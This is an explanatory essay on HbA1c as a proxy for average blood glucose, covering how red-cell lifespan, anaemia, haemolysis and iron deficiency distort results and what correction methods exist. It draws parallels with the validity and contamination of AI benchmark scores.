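# HbA1c as a proxy for blood glucose, and what its failures suggest about AI benchmark scores

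## What do an HbA1c result and a benchmark score stand in for?

Haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is the share of a person's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose bound to it. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and to follow treatment, because one blood sample indicates how high a person's glucose has been over the past two to three months. An AI benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, customers and regulators use the scores to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release.

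Both numbers are proxies for something harder to measure. An HbA1c result stands in for glycaemia, the level of glucose in the blood over time. A benchmark score stands in for a capability, such as competence at programming, or a safety property, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The general term for what a proxy stands in for is "target property". A proxy can mislead even when people measure it correctly. HbA1c is an unusually well-documented case because doctors know many of the conditions that distort it, and often by how much.

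### What HbA1c measures

Glucose attaches to haemoglobin without an enzyme. Liddy, Grundy and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the use of haemoglobin A1c*, describe how glucose first forms a loose, reversible bond with the protein, and how this bond then rearranges into a permanent one. This can happen at dozens of places on the molecule, but the HbA1c test measures only the glucose attached to the amino acid at the start of each of haemoglobin's two β chains. That site accounts for about 80% of all glycated haemoglobin. The bonds form faster when there is more glucose in the blood, and they last as long as the red blood cell does.

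A red cell lives for about 120 days, so a blood sample contains cells of every age from new to four months old. The HbA1c result is an average weighted toward recent glucose. NGSP, the American programme that certifies HbA1c assays, reports in *HbA1c and Estimated Average Glucose (eAG)* that glucose in the last 30 days contributes substantially more than glucose 90 to 120 days ago. Glucose from a hundred days ago reached only the cells that were circulating then, most of which have since died, while last week's glucose reached nearly every cell in the sample. HbA1c can therefore change noticeably within weeks of a change in treatment, and it depends on how long the cells live as well as on glucose.

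For people who are not pregnant, the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the HbA1c threshold for diabetes at 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) and the range for prediabetes, a state of raised risk, at 5.7% to 6.4% (39 to 47 mmol/mol). Diagnosing diabetes requires two abnormal results unless a person's glucose is unmistakably high. Risk rises continuously across the whole range, so no biological boundary separates 6.4% from 6.5%. But a tenth of a percentage point can decide who gets a diagnosis, so a modest distortion matters more near the threshold than far from it.

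Patients who check their own glucose see it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and a percentage of haemoglobin means little to them. The A1C-Derived Average Glucose (ADAG) study set out to connect the two scales. Its investigators followed 507 people at 10 centres: 268 with type 1 diabetes, 159 with type 2 and 80 without diabetes. Over three months each person supplied about 2,700 glucose values, partly from fingerstick tests and partly from continuous glucose monitoring (CGM), in which a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A central laboratory measured HbA1c at the end. The study's report, *Translating the A1C assay into estimated average glucose values* (2008), gives the line that best fitted the data:

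average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c (%) − 46.7

An HbA1c of 5.7% thus corresponds to an average of about 117 mg/dL (6.5 mmol/L), and 6.5% to about 140 mg/dL (7.8 mmol/L). Each further percentage point adds 28.7 mg/dL. The line accounted for 84% of the variation in average glucose between participants (R² = 0.84), so two people with the same HbA1c can have rather different averages.

An older equation shows how much the conversion from HbA1c to average glucose depends on how glucose was measured. It came from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), whose participants took seven fingerstick readings on one day every three months. NGSP reports the equation as average glucose = 35.6 × HbA1c − 77.3. For an HbA1c of 7%, it gives 172 mg/dL, while the ADAG equation gives 154 mg/dL. The proposed explanation is that ADAG sampled glucose far more often and so got a more representative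 average.

### Why doctors trust the test

The case for HbA1c rests mainly on two large trials that tied it to damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, which is what patients care about. One of them, the DCCT, ran from 1983 to 1993 and assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional treatment. Mean HbA1c was about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group (Braffett, Bebu and colleagues, 2025, *The NIDDK Takes on the Complications of Type 1 Diabetes*). Intensive treatment cut the risk of onset or progression of small-vessel complications by 35% to 76%.

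The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) did the same for type 2 diabetes, with 3,867 newly diagnosed patients and a smaller gap in HbA1c between the groups. Over ten years, HbA1c was 7.0% with intensive treatment and 7.9% with conventional treatment, according to *Intensive blood-glucose control with sulphonylureas or insulin compared with conventional treatment* (1998). Intensive treatment reduced small-vessel complications by 25%. The difference in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance, and the intensively treated patients had more episodes of dangerously low glucose. *Association of glycaemia with macrovascular and microvascular complications of type 2 diabetes* (2000), a separate observational analysis of the same study, linked each percentage point lower in HbA1c to 37% fewer small-vessel complications and 14% fewer heart attacks. There was no apparent level below which the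 benefit stopped.

These trials could not randomise HbA1c itself. In the UKPDS, the intensive group's doctors aimed for a fasting glucose below 6 mmol/L, and HbA1c measured how far overall glycaemia had followed. The trials establish that among patients of this kind, treatment that lowered HbA1c also prevented harm. Even among these patients, two people with the same HbA1c today can face different risks because their glucose differed a decade ago. Braffett and colleagues report that the advantage of the DCCT's intensive group persisted for about ten years after the two groups' HbA1c had converged. *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) found a similar lasting benefit in the UKPDS, with no sign of waning up to 24 years after the trial.

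Trial results are useful to an ordinary clinic only if its laboratory measures HbA1c on the same scale as the trial did, which clinics could not safely assume in the early 1990s. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* dates the start of standardization to 1993, when the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to make different assays traceable to the DCCT's results. NGSP finished that work in 1996. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine then developed a reference method in which an enzyme cuts a short fragment from the end of the β chain and the laboratory counts the fragments with and without glucose.

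Standardisation has reduced but not eliminated disagreement between laboratories. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes a European trial in which 2,166 laboratories tested the same samples; overall bias was low, but laboratories still differed. According to Lenters-Westra, Fokkert and colleagues (2025) in *Managing discordance between HbA1c and glucose management indicator*, one laboratory could report 6.1% and another 6.9% for a sample with a true value of 6.5%, and both would pass external quality checks.

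### How a benchmark produces a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarks to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. The paper lists four components of a benchmark: a defined problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public ranking of models. Its example is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, the metric is the share of test images that a model gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

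Benchmarks for today's general-purpose language models usually drop the training part, because developers have already trained the model on a vast body of text. The evaluator starts from a set of items, which may be exam questions, programming tasks or requests for harmful information. A prompt wraps each item in instructions and sometimes in worked examples. The evaluator also decides which tools the model may use, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and how many attempts and how much computation it gets. A grader then marks each answer. The grader can be a comparison with an answer key, a set of automatic tests for code, a human expert or another language model. Finally the evaluator averages the marks:

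score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items and gᵢ is the mark on item i, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model that solves 160 of 200 programming problems scores 80%.

The simplest thing to infer from that 80% is how the model would do on further problems from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this inference is sound if the test items are independent of the model (for instance, it has not been trained on them), are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. With 200 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. This interval covers only the chance variation from choosing items, so it would be just as narrow if the model had memorised half the answers.

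People who look at a benchmark score seldom want to know only how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. They want to know whether it can do a programmer's work, or whether a hospital can safely let patients talk to it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a measurement, an evaluation that interprets it, and a claim. In its mathematical example, the measurement is that a system answers 15 of 20 Olympiad problems correctly, the evaluation is that it is proficient at competition algebra, and the claim is that it reasons about mathematics at a human level. In its safety example, someone counts a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions and goes on to claim that the model is ready for use.

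The further a claim goes beyond the score, the more evidence it needs. Olympiad results give fair support to the claim that the system can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, which anyone could check by giving it those problems. They give much weaker support to a claim about mathematical reasoning, an abstract property that no single test fully covers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Scholars of testing disagree about whether validity belongs to the test itself or to a particular interpretation of its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the second view, under which the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. On this view, researchers defend a claim by writing down the assumptions that link it to the score and looking for evidence on each.

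The choice also matters outside research. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have stricter obligations.

### Proxy, target and modifiers

HbA1c and benchmark scores have a common structure that a short formula can express:

S = f(T, M) + e

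S is the proxy, T is the target property, M is the set of modifiers (all factors other than the target that change the proxy's value), and e is error in measuring the proxy. For HbA1c, T is blood glucose and the main modifier is the average age of the red cells in the sample. For a programming benchmark, T is programming ability, and the modifiers include the wording of the prompt, the tools and computation available to the model, and any earlier exposure to the test items.

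When researchers validate a proxy, they observe how S varies with T in a particular group of people or models, under conditions where the modifiers have particular values, M₀. The ADAG line is a reading rule based on such observations. It converts S into T on the assumption that M is close to M₀. If M has changed, the rule still gives an estimate of T, but the estimate includes the modifiers' effect on S. If unusual red cells raise or lower HbA1c by half a point, the ADAG line overestimates or underestimates average glucose by about 14 mg/dL. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the conditions in which someone validated a measure and those in which someone uses it.

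Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has an exact condition for when a score means the same thing in different groups. It is measurement invariance:

P(score | target, group) = P(score | target)

In words, once the true level of the target property is fixed, knowing which group a person or model belongs to gives you no further information about the score. Take two people whose glucose averages 154 mg/dL, which the ADAG equation pairs with an HbA1c of 7.0%. Suppose the first person is typical of the ADAG participants and has that value. The second has a condition that destroys red cells early, so the haemoglobin has had less time to collect glucose, and their HbA1c is 6.2% (an invented figure). The laboratory has measured both samples correctly, but the ADAG equation converts the second result to an average of 131 mg/dL, and the result falls below the 6.5% threshold for diabetes. At the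 same average glucose, people with and without the condition have different probabilities of a result above 6.5%, so the independence equation fails.

Researchers still dispute whether invariance holds across ethnic groups. The ADAG investigators found no significant difference in the line by age, sex, type of diabetes, ethnicity or smoking. But with 507 participants, the subgroups were small, and the analysis could have missed real differences. Mass General's *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and HbA1c Differs by Race/Ethnicity* describes a later study of 1,454 participants in GRADE, an American trial of diabetes drugs, which did find consistent differences between ethnic groups in how HbA1c related to average glucose from CGM. The study also found differences with glycated albumin, a blood protein that collects glucose without involving red cells, so red-cell lifespan cannot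 be the whole explanation. The American Diabetes Association still calls the matter controversial, and adds that HbA1c appears to predict complications about equally well in Black and non-Hispanic White people. A proxy may therefore lack invariance for one target, such as average glucose, but come close to it for another, such as the risk of complications.

The equation applies to AI models in the same way. If two models have equal programming ability but only one was trained on the benchmark's problems and solutions, that model's expected score is higher, however carefully the evaluator grades the answers.

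Comparing groups on a common scale requires invariance, but even then the same score can have different implications in different populations. A doctor wants to know the probability of the target given the score, which by Bayes' rule also depends on how common each level of the target is in the population. An HbA1c just above 6.5% is more likely to be a chance fluctuation where diabetes is rare than where it is common. This is one reason doctors require a second abnormal result.

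### Measurement error and interpretation error

The term e in the formula covers errors in measuring the proxy itself. Some people inherit a variant form of haemoglobin that certain assays miscount. One common type of analyser sorts haemoglobin molecules by electric charge and calculates HbA1c from the size of each fraction. A variant with a different charge can land in the wrong fraction. Liddy and colleagues cite a comparison in which an analyser of this type, the HA-8160, read 2.17 percentage points too low at an HbA1c of 6% in carriers of the variant haemoglobin D. The analyser failed to count glucose that was attached to the haemoglobin. An assay that is insensitive to the variant avoids this error.

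An interpretation error occurs when the proxy is measured correctly but no longer has its usual relation to the target. Someone recovering from a large loss of blood has unusually young red cells, which have had little time to collect glucose. Their HbA1c result is falsely low whichever assay the laboratory uses, as NGSP notes in its guidance for laboratories.

Benchmarks have both problems too. A grader that compares text with an answer key may mark "1/2" wrong because the key lists "0.5". This is a measurement error, because the model solved the problem but got no credit. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, produces an interpretation error. The model's answers are correct and graded correctly, so the score is accurate for those items, but it is no longer good evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

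Problems with the assay and with interpretation can occur together. Lenters-Westra and colleagues list haemoglobin variants inherited from one parent as a problem for the assay, and variants inherited from both parents as a problem for both the assay and the interpretation. When variants are inherited from both parents, they advise laboratories not to report HbA1c and doctors to rely on CGM.

A corrected answer key or a different assay removes a measurement error. Neither helps with an interpretation error, nor does repeating the test, because the modifier is still present. Correcting an interpretation error requires a measure that the modifier does not affect. The American Diabetes Association therefore recommends using plasma glucose to diagnose diabetes in people whose condition alters the relation between HbA1c and glycaemia. For a contaminated benchmark, the nearest equivalent is a set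 of problems written after the model's training ended.

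## Why does HbA1c depend on red blood cells as well as on glucose?

Apart from glucose, HbA1c depends mainly on mean red-cell age, the average age in days of the red cells in a blood sample. The chemistry is simple enough that we can calculate how much a change in cell age alters HbA1c.

### From one red cell to a blood sample

Some of the loose bonds that glucose forms with haemoglobin break before they can become permanent. Kameyama, Okumiya and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant*, combine these steps into one rate constant:

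k = k₁k₃ / (k₂ + k₃)

Here k₁ is the rate at which glucose attaches, k₂ the rate at which it detaches, and k₃ the rate at which a loose bond becomes permanent. Therefore k₃ / (k₂ + k₃) is the share of loose bonds that become permanent.

A red cell enters the blood with almost no glycated haemoglobin. If glucose stays constant at G, the glycated share of the cell's haemoglobin after t days is 1 − e^(−kGt), which is a little less than kGt. At 180 mg/dL, with the value of k given below, this share is about 1.3% after 10 days and 13.6% after 116 days. Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Red cell life span heterogeneity in hematologically normal people*, labelled people's red cells with biotin, recovered labelled cells at intervals as they aged, and found that HbA1c built up in them at a steady rate.

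If every cell lives for L days, a blood sample contains equal numbers of each age from 0 to L, and the mean age is L/2. Averaging the glycated share over all these cells gives, very nearly, the equation that Kameyama and colleagues use:

x / (1 − 2x/3) = k × average glucose × mean red-cell age

In this equation, x is HbA1c as a fraction on the international (IFCC) reference scale, so 50 mmol/mol is 0.050. Glucose is in mg/dL, age is in days, and k is 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ dL/mg/day. The term 2x/3 is a small correction, included because glucose can attach only to haemoglobin that is still free, and older cells have less of it. Without this correction, HbA1c would be exactly proportional to glucose multiplied by cell age. Doubling a person's glucose has the same effect on HbA1c as doubling the age of their red cells.

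The equation describes a steady state, which HbA1c takes months to reach after average glucose changes. If every red blood cell lives for L days, about 1 − (1 − t/L)² of the eventual change has appeared after t days. For a lifespan of 120 days, that is 44% after 30 days, 75% after 60 and 94% after 90.

This delay complicates a Japanese trial of the diabetes drug imeglimin. In *Imeglimin may affect hemoglobin A1c accuracy via prolongation of erythrocyte lifespan*, Osonoi, Shirabe and colleagues (2025) gave the drug to 29 people, with no control group. After a month, their mean HbA1c was 7.2%, but their sensor glucose implied 6.6%. The researchers suggest that the drug makes red cells live longer. But both figures had started at 7.5%, so the delay alone would have left HbA1c at about 7.1%. The evidence is somewhat better at two months, when the delay alone would have left HbA1c at about 6.9%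 but it was still 7.2%.

### Three people with the same glucose

Converting HbA1c to per cent takes a second equation:

HbA1c (%) = 0.0915 × HbA1c (mmol/mol) + 2.153

The constant 2.153 is there because the older methods behind the per cent scale also counted some other substances as HbA1c.

Suppose three people have a constant glucose of 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L), but their red cells have mean ages of 58, 40 and 29 days. For the person with 58-day cells, k × glucose × age is 0.0731. That makes x 0.0697, or 69.7 mmol/mol, which is an HbA1c of 8.5%. The last column of the table shows the average glucose a doctor would infer from each result using the ADAG line.

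| Mean red-cell age (days) | HbA1c (mmol/mol) | HbA1c (%) | Average glucose inferred from HbA1c (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 69.7 | 8.5 | 198 |
| 40 | 48.8 | 6.6 | 143 |
| 29 | 35.7 | 5.4 | 109 |

The person with 29-day cells has an HbA1c below the prediabetes threshold of 5.7%, but the same glucose as someone whose HbA1c is well into the diabetic range.

On the ADAG line, an average glucose of 180 mg/dL corresponds to an HbA1c of 7.9%. The kinetic equation gives 7.9% at a mean cell age of 52 days, but 8.5% at 58 days. Some of that difference may come from the value of k. Kameyama and colleagues had no sensor data for their participants, none of whom had diabetes, so they assumed an average glucose of 100 mg/dL for everyone. That may be too low, because the participants with normal red cells had a mean HbA1c of 5.78%, which is just inside the prediabetes range and corresponds to 119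 mg/dL on the ADAG line. If 119 was their true average, k would be about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the person with 58-day cells would have an HbA1c of 7.5% instead of 8.5%. The table's percentages are therefore uncertain by about one percentage point. The relative effect of cell age is much more certain, because halving the age roughly halves HbA1c in mmol/mol whatever the value of k.

### When red cells die early

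Haemolysis is the premature destruction of red cells. Kameyama and colleagues compared 31 people who had anaemia from haemolysis with 76 who did not. They estimated mean red-cell age from creatine, which is more concentrated in young red cells than in old ones. The estimate was 29.0 days for the group with haemolysis and 58.5 days for the group without.

The two groups had similar glycated albumin, 13.1% and 13.6%, which suggests that their glucose was similar, but their HbA1c was 4.05% and 5.78%. On the ADAG line, 4.05% corresponds to an average glucose of about 70 mg/dL, a level at which doctors start to worry about low glucose.

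The equation predicts this gap well. Fitting k only to the people without haemolysis gives 6.94 × 10⁻⁶, almost the same as fitting it to everyone. With that value and a cell age of 29 days, the equation predicts an HbA1c of 4.0%. The main weakness is the formula for estimating cell age from creatine. It is based on data from 21 patients, published in 1979, and the chemical test used at the time also reacted to other substances.

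Doctors can also use the equation in reverse to estimate red-cell age from HbA1c and glucose. Kameyama and colleagues tried this on three published cases of diabetes with haemolysis, in which other doctors had measured red-cell survival with radioactive chromium. The equation gave a mean age of 37 days, and the chromium method gave 41. Three patients are too few to show that the methods agree, and for one the results differed by a factor of almost 1.5. But all three had normal haemoglobin levels, so a normal-looking blood count does not rule out short-lived red cells.

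### How much healthy people differ

Cohen and colleagues studied six people with diabetes and six without, all with normal blood by the usual tests. Mean red-cell age ranged from 39 to 56 days in those with diabetes and from 38 to 60 days in the others. The ADAG line pairs an average glucose of 140 mg/dL with an HbA1c of 6.5%, the diagnostic threshold for diabetes. At that same glucose, the kinetic equation gives a normal HbA1c of 5.5% if the mean cell age is 38 days, and 7.3%, which is in the diabetic range, if it is 60 days.

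Twelve people are too few to show how common such extremes are. *Estimating Glycemia From HbA1c and CGM* (Tozzo, Genco and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usual size of the error from 985 periods of 90 days, each with nearly complete sensor data, in 315 adults, most of whom had type 1 diabetes. Influences other than glucose, which the study represented by mean red-cell age, caused an average error of 12 mg/dL in the average glucose calculated from HbA1c, equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c. In one case in twenty, the error was at least 29 mg/dL, or one percentage point.

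Sensors worn only briefly were no more accurate. An estimate from 14 days of CGM differed from the 90-day average by 14 mg/dL, and averaging it with the HbA1c estimate reduced the error to 10 mg/dL. There is no perfect measure of 90-day glucose, so the researchers had to construct the reference values for these comparisons. They add that large mismatches between HbA1c and CGM may persist, because a person's red-cell characteristics are fairly stable. A patient whose HbA1c is half a percentage point too low this year will probably have the same error next year, so the trend in their results can be informative even though each result is wrong.

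### Correcting HbA1c for red-cell lifespan

If the error is stable, a doctor could measure it once and correct for it afterwards. Roy Malka, John Higgins and colleagues proposed this in 2016. In the version Harvard Medical School describes, a patient wears a glucose sensor for a few weeks, and the doctor calculates the mean red-cell age that would explain the patient's HbA1c, given the average glucose the sensor recorded. After the patient stops wearing the sensor, the doctor uses that age to interpret later HbA1c results. The method assumes that red-cell lifespan stays constant within a person, and Higgins's group had earlier found that it varies by only about 1%.

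The researchers tested the correction on more than 200 patients, and it cut errors by more than half. The standard conversion differed from the sensor's average by 15 mg/dL or more in one patient in three, compared with one in ten for the corrected conversion. One patient had an HbA1c of 8.1%, which the standard conversion turns into 186 mg/dL. Correcting for a mean red-cell age of 45 days raised the estimate to 209 mg/dL, close to the sensor's average of 210. HealthDay (2016) described the researchers as industry-funded.

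*Researchers improve on blood glucose estimation* (medwireNews, 2016) reports that the team's modelling attributed to red-cell age all the variation in HbA1c that glucose did not explain. This conclusion is less secure than the correction. In the kinetic equation, k (the rate at which haemoglobin collects glucose) and cell age appear only as a product, so one HbA1c result and one glucose average cannot separate them. If someone's haemoglobin collects glucose unusually fast, the calculation will return a high red-cell age even if their cells have an ordinary lifespan. The correction would still work, because it needs only the product, but the calculated age would partly reflect k.

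HbA1c may depend on how fast glucose enters red blood cells. Hsieh (2026), in *HbA1c reconsidered*, cites a mouse experiment in which four weeks of low oxygen doubled the amount of a glucose transporter in new red cells and tripled their glucose uptake. If low oxygen has the same effect in people, HbA1c would overstate their blood glucose. Hsieh presents this as a hypothesis, since no human study has yet measured the transporter, the glucose inside red cells and the error in HbA1c together.

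Xu, Bergenstal and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing shortfalls of laboratory HbA1c*, tried to estimate red cell lifespan and glucose uptake separately. Both affect the level at which HbA1c settles, but how quickly it responds to a change in glucose depends mainly on how fast the body replaces its red cells. The method therefore needs at least two HbA1c results, with sensor data in between that show enough variation in glucose. Of 287 people in two European trials, 131 met these requirements, and the median estimated lifespan of their red cells was 100 days.

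Xu and colleagues then calculated what each person's HbA1c would have been if their red blood cells had a standard lifespan of 106 days. The adjustment was under one percentage point for 90 people, one to two points for 21, two to three for 12 and more than three for 8. Two people had the same laboratory result of 7.9%, but the adjusted value was 9.3% for the one whose red cells lived 89 days and 7.8% for the one whose cells lived 107 days.

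The researchers tested the model by predicting HbA1c results they had held back. In the European data, its predictions were off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.66 for the usual formula that converts sensor glucose to an expected HbA1c. So the model captures something stable about each person. But this doesn't show that the adjusted value is a better guide to a patient's health, and Xu and colleagues agree that nobody has shown that it predicts complications better than ordinary HbA1c. Abbott, which makes the glucose sensors used in the trials, paid for the study and employed two of its four authors.

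In his peer review, which the journal published, Kameyama wrote that the study had not confirmed its method, and he recommended comparing the adjusted values with average glucose from the sensors. Xu and colleagues replied that this would be difficult, because adjusted HbA1c reflects glucose inside cells and sensors measure it outside them. Kameyama also noted that the estimated glycation constant varied more than twofold between people, from 4.0 to 10 × 10⁻⁶, and suspected that estimating two quantities at once had made both estimates unstable. Xu and colleagues think people really do differ that much in glucose uptake.

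The choice of units he objects to noticeably changes the results. The adjustment rescales the whole per cent value, including 2.153 points unrelated to glycation. Applying the same formula to the IFCC value moves the person whose red blood cells live 89 days from 7.9% to 8.9%, not 9.3%.

In *Red Blood Cell Lifespan < 74 Days Can Clinically Reduce Hb1Ac Levels*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) used a breath test to estimate red cell lifespan in 464 people with type 2 diabetes. Red cells release carbon monoxide when they break down, so the amount in a person's breath, together with their haemoglobin level, indicates how long their cells live. The group with the shortest-lived cells had the highest average glucose, yet HbA1c did not differ significantly between groups. Lifespan explained about 14% of the variation in HbA1c among people whose cells lived less than 75 days, but only about 1%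 among everyone else.

In *Rectify the impact of shorter red blood cell lifespan upon HbA1c*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 416 patients from the same hospital. They suggest that high glucose may shorten the life of red cells. If so, red cell lifespan itself depends on glucose, and HbA1c would understate glucose most in the people whose glucose is highest. But treatment could also produce the pattern, because doctors who adjust medication until HbA1c looks acceptable will leave patients with short-lived red cells at a higher true glucose than other patients.

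HbA1c was typically about 0.9 points lower than average glucose implied in patients whose red cells lived 66 days or less, with almost no gap in those whose cells lived at least 90 days. The kinetic equation predicts a larger effect. At an average glucose of 154 mg/dL, shortening the lifespan from 100 to 60 days should lower HbA1c by about 1.9 points. Noise in the breath test may explain part of the difference. Lifespans in Zhou and colleagues' healthy volunteers had a standard deviation of 31 days, about twice the spread that Cohen and colleagues' labelling method implies. Random error in measuring lifespan would make its effect on HbA1c look smaller than it is.

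Zhang and colleagues fitted two correction formulas, with lifespan in days and HbA1c in per cent:

- 66 days or less: corrected HbA1c = 1.127 × HbA1c − 0.05629 × lifespan + 3.178
- 67 to 89 days: corrected HbA1c = 0.7569 × HbA1c − 0.004772 × lifespan + 2.394

For a measured HbA1c of 6.5% and a red blood cell lifespan of 60 days, the corrected value is 7.1%. The researchers tested the formulas on 100 more patients from the hospital and 165 people from the surrounding communities to see how well the corrected value identified those whose average glucose corresponded to an HbA1c above 7%. The area under the curve was 0.79 in both groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study does not report how well uncorrected HbA1c did on the same task, so it is hard to say how much the correction helped.

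The formulas also give results that contradict the mechanism. If someone's red blood cells live for 70 days and their measured HbA1c is 9%, the corrected value is 8.9%, although correcting for short-lived cells should always raise the figure. Fitting a straight line to noisy data often has this effect because it pulls extreme values toward the average. Zhang and colleagues did not account for anaemia, kidney disease or differences in glycation rate, and they call for validation in other populations.

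*Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* (Piloya-Were, Nyangabayaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a sensor-based correction in Uganda, in clinics that can measure HbA1c but cannot afford continuous monitoring, where the correction could be most useful. In the study, 64 children and young adults with type 1 diabetes wore three sensors in succession. The researchers used the first two to calculate each person's correction and applied it to the HbA1c measured after the third. Laboratory HbA1c accounted for 40% of the variation in average glucose between participants, and corrected HbA1c accounted for 84%. Some of this improvement came from the study's design, because the average glucose was calculated from all three sensors, including the two used for the correction. Abbott funded this study as well.

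Even so, the researchers concluded that the corrected value was not a reliable guide for insulin dosing. Half the participants had an average glucose above 250 mg/dL, and more than a third of these also spent over 4% of their time below 70 mg/dL. In this last group, raising insulin to lower the average could make the episodes of low glucose worse, even if the average was estimated accurately.

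## Which conditions make HbA1c read too high or too low, and by how much?

Most conditions that distort HbA1c act through red-cell age, and many patients have two or three of them at once, sometimes with opposite effects.

### Bleeding, haemolysis and iron deficiency

Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, and its effect on HbA1c depends on the cause. Haemolysis lowers HbA1c, by 1.7 percentage points in the comparison by Kameyama and colleagues. G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects red cells, lowered HbA1c by about 0.9 points in *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a study of Africans living in America.

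Bleeding lowers HbA1c for a few months. If someone with an HbA1c of 7.9% loses a fifth of their red cells and then replaces them, the result drops to about 6.8% with no change in average glucose, then climbs back as the new cells age. A blood transfusion has a similar effect in people with diabetes, because the donors' haemoglobin usually carries less glucose than their own. If a quarter of a patient's haemoglobin comes from donors with an HbA1c of 5.3%, a result that would have been 9.0% will be 8.1%.

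Iron deficiency tends to raise HbA1c. The body needs iron to make haemoglobin, so a shortage slows the production of red cells and leaves a larger share of old ones. Iron treatment speeds production up again, and the young cells bring HbA1c back down.

Two reviews from 2026 both estimated that iron-deficiency anaemia raises HbA1c by an average of 0.66 percentage points, but they drew different conclusions. *Iron Deficiency, Iron Deficiency Anemia, and HbA1c Levels in Nondiabetic Adults* (Elagib, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled the six studies with the most reliable data, covering 400 adults with the condition and 418 without. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.37 to 1.68, did not rule out an average effect of zero. *Interference of iron deficiency in glycated hemoglobin testing and its clinical implications* (Souza and Domingueti, 2026) pooled 30 studies and accepted research on children,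 pregnant women and people with diabetes. Its interval was 0.31 to 1.00, and it concluded that iron-deficiency anaemia falsely raises HbA1c.

The second interval is narrower mainly because it is based on more studies. But it describes only the average across studies, and their results vary widely. Elagib and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −2.26 and 3.58 points. One Indian study in their review reported a mean HbA1c of 9.1% in anaemic people without diabetes and 5.2% in the comparison group. On the ADAG line, 9.1% corresponds to an average glucose of 214 mg/dL, so either iron deficiency had an extraordinary effect or something was wrong with the data. Another Indian study found a lower mean in the anaemic group, 4.6% compared with 5.5%.

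Large population surveys, which had the lowest risk of bias, found much smaller differences. In the United States, iron deficiency was associated with an HbA1c 0.04 points higher among women and 0.14 points higher among men. In South Korea, HbA1c was 0.11 points higher in people with iron-deficiency anaemia. Despite this small average difference, 51% of the Korean participants with iron-deficiency anaemia had an HbA1c of at least 5.7%, compared with 34% of those without anaemia. The groups did not differ significantly at the 6.5% threshold. Surveys mostly reach people with mild deficiency, so severe cases may have larger errors.

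Studies of iron treatment have the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but their results are mixed. Souza and Domingueti found that HbA1c fell by an average of 0.50 points across 14 studies. Elagib and colleagues examined nine treatment studies, of which six reported falls of 0.31 to 1.74 points and three reported rises. In one of those three, the tables show a rise from 4.63% to 5.82%, but the written conclusion describes a fall. None of the nine had a low risk of bias.

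Bleeding may explain some of the inconsistency. *Influence of Iron Deficiency on HbA1c Levels in Pregnant Women* (Hashimoto and Koga, 2018) points out that many people become iron deficient because they lose blood, through menstruation or from the gut. Blood loss makes their red cells younger while iron deficiency makes them older, so the net effect depends on which is stronger. People who are iron deficient because of their diet don't have the blood loss to offset the deficiency, so their HbA1c should rise more.

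The cell-age explanation for iron-deficiency anaemia's effect on HbA1c is also less certain than it seems. NGSP's *Factors that Interfere with HbA1c Test Results* links the anaemia to higher fructosamine, a measure of glucose attached to proteins in blood serum. Red-cell age cannot affect those proteins. One proposal is that malondialdehyde, a by-product of oxidative damage that is more abundant in people with the anaemia, makes glucose attach to haemoglobin faster. But Hashimoto and Koga found no relation between iron levels and glycated albumin, which is also a serum protein, so the evidence that the anaemia increases glycation generally is mixed.

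Many people are iron-deficient without being anaemic. In *Comparative assessment of the impact of iron deficiency on HbA1c accuracy*, Mukasa, Mubiru and colleagues (2026) studied 146 people in Uganda who had type 2 diabetes but not anaemia, and classed 43 of them as iron-deficient. Each participant wore a glucose sensor for up to 14 days. HbA1c did not differ significantly between the two groups. After adjustment for age, sex, weight and medical history, it was 0.72 points lower in the deficient group (interval −1.58 to 0.14). HbA1c also correlated strongly with average sensor glucose in both groups (0.93 with deficiency, 0.88 without), and the researchers concluded that it remains reliable in such patients.

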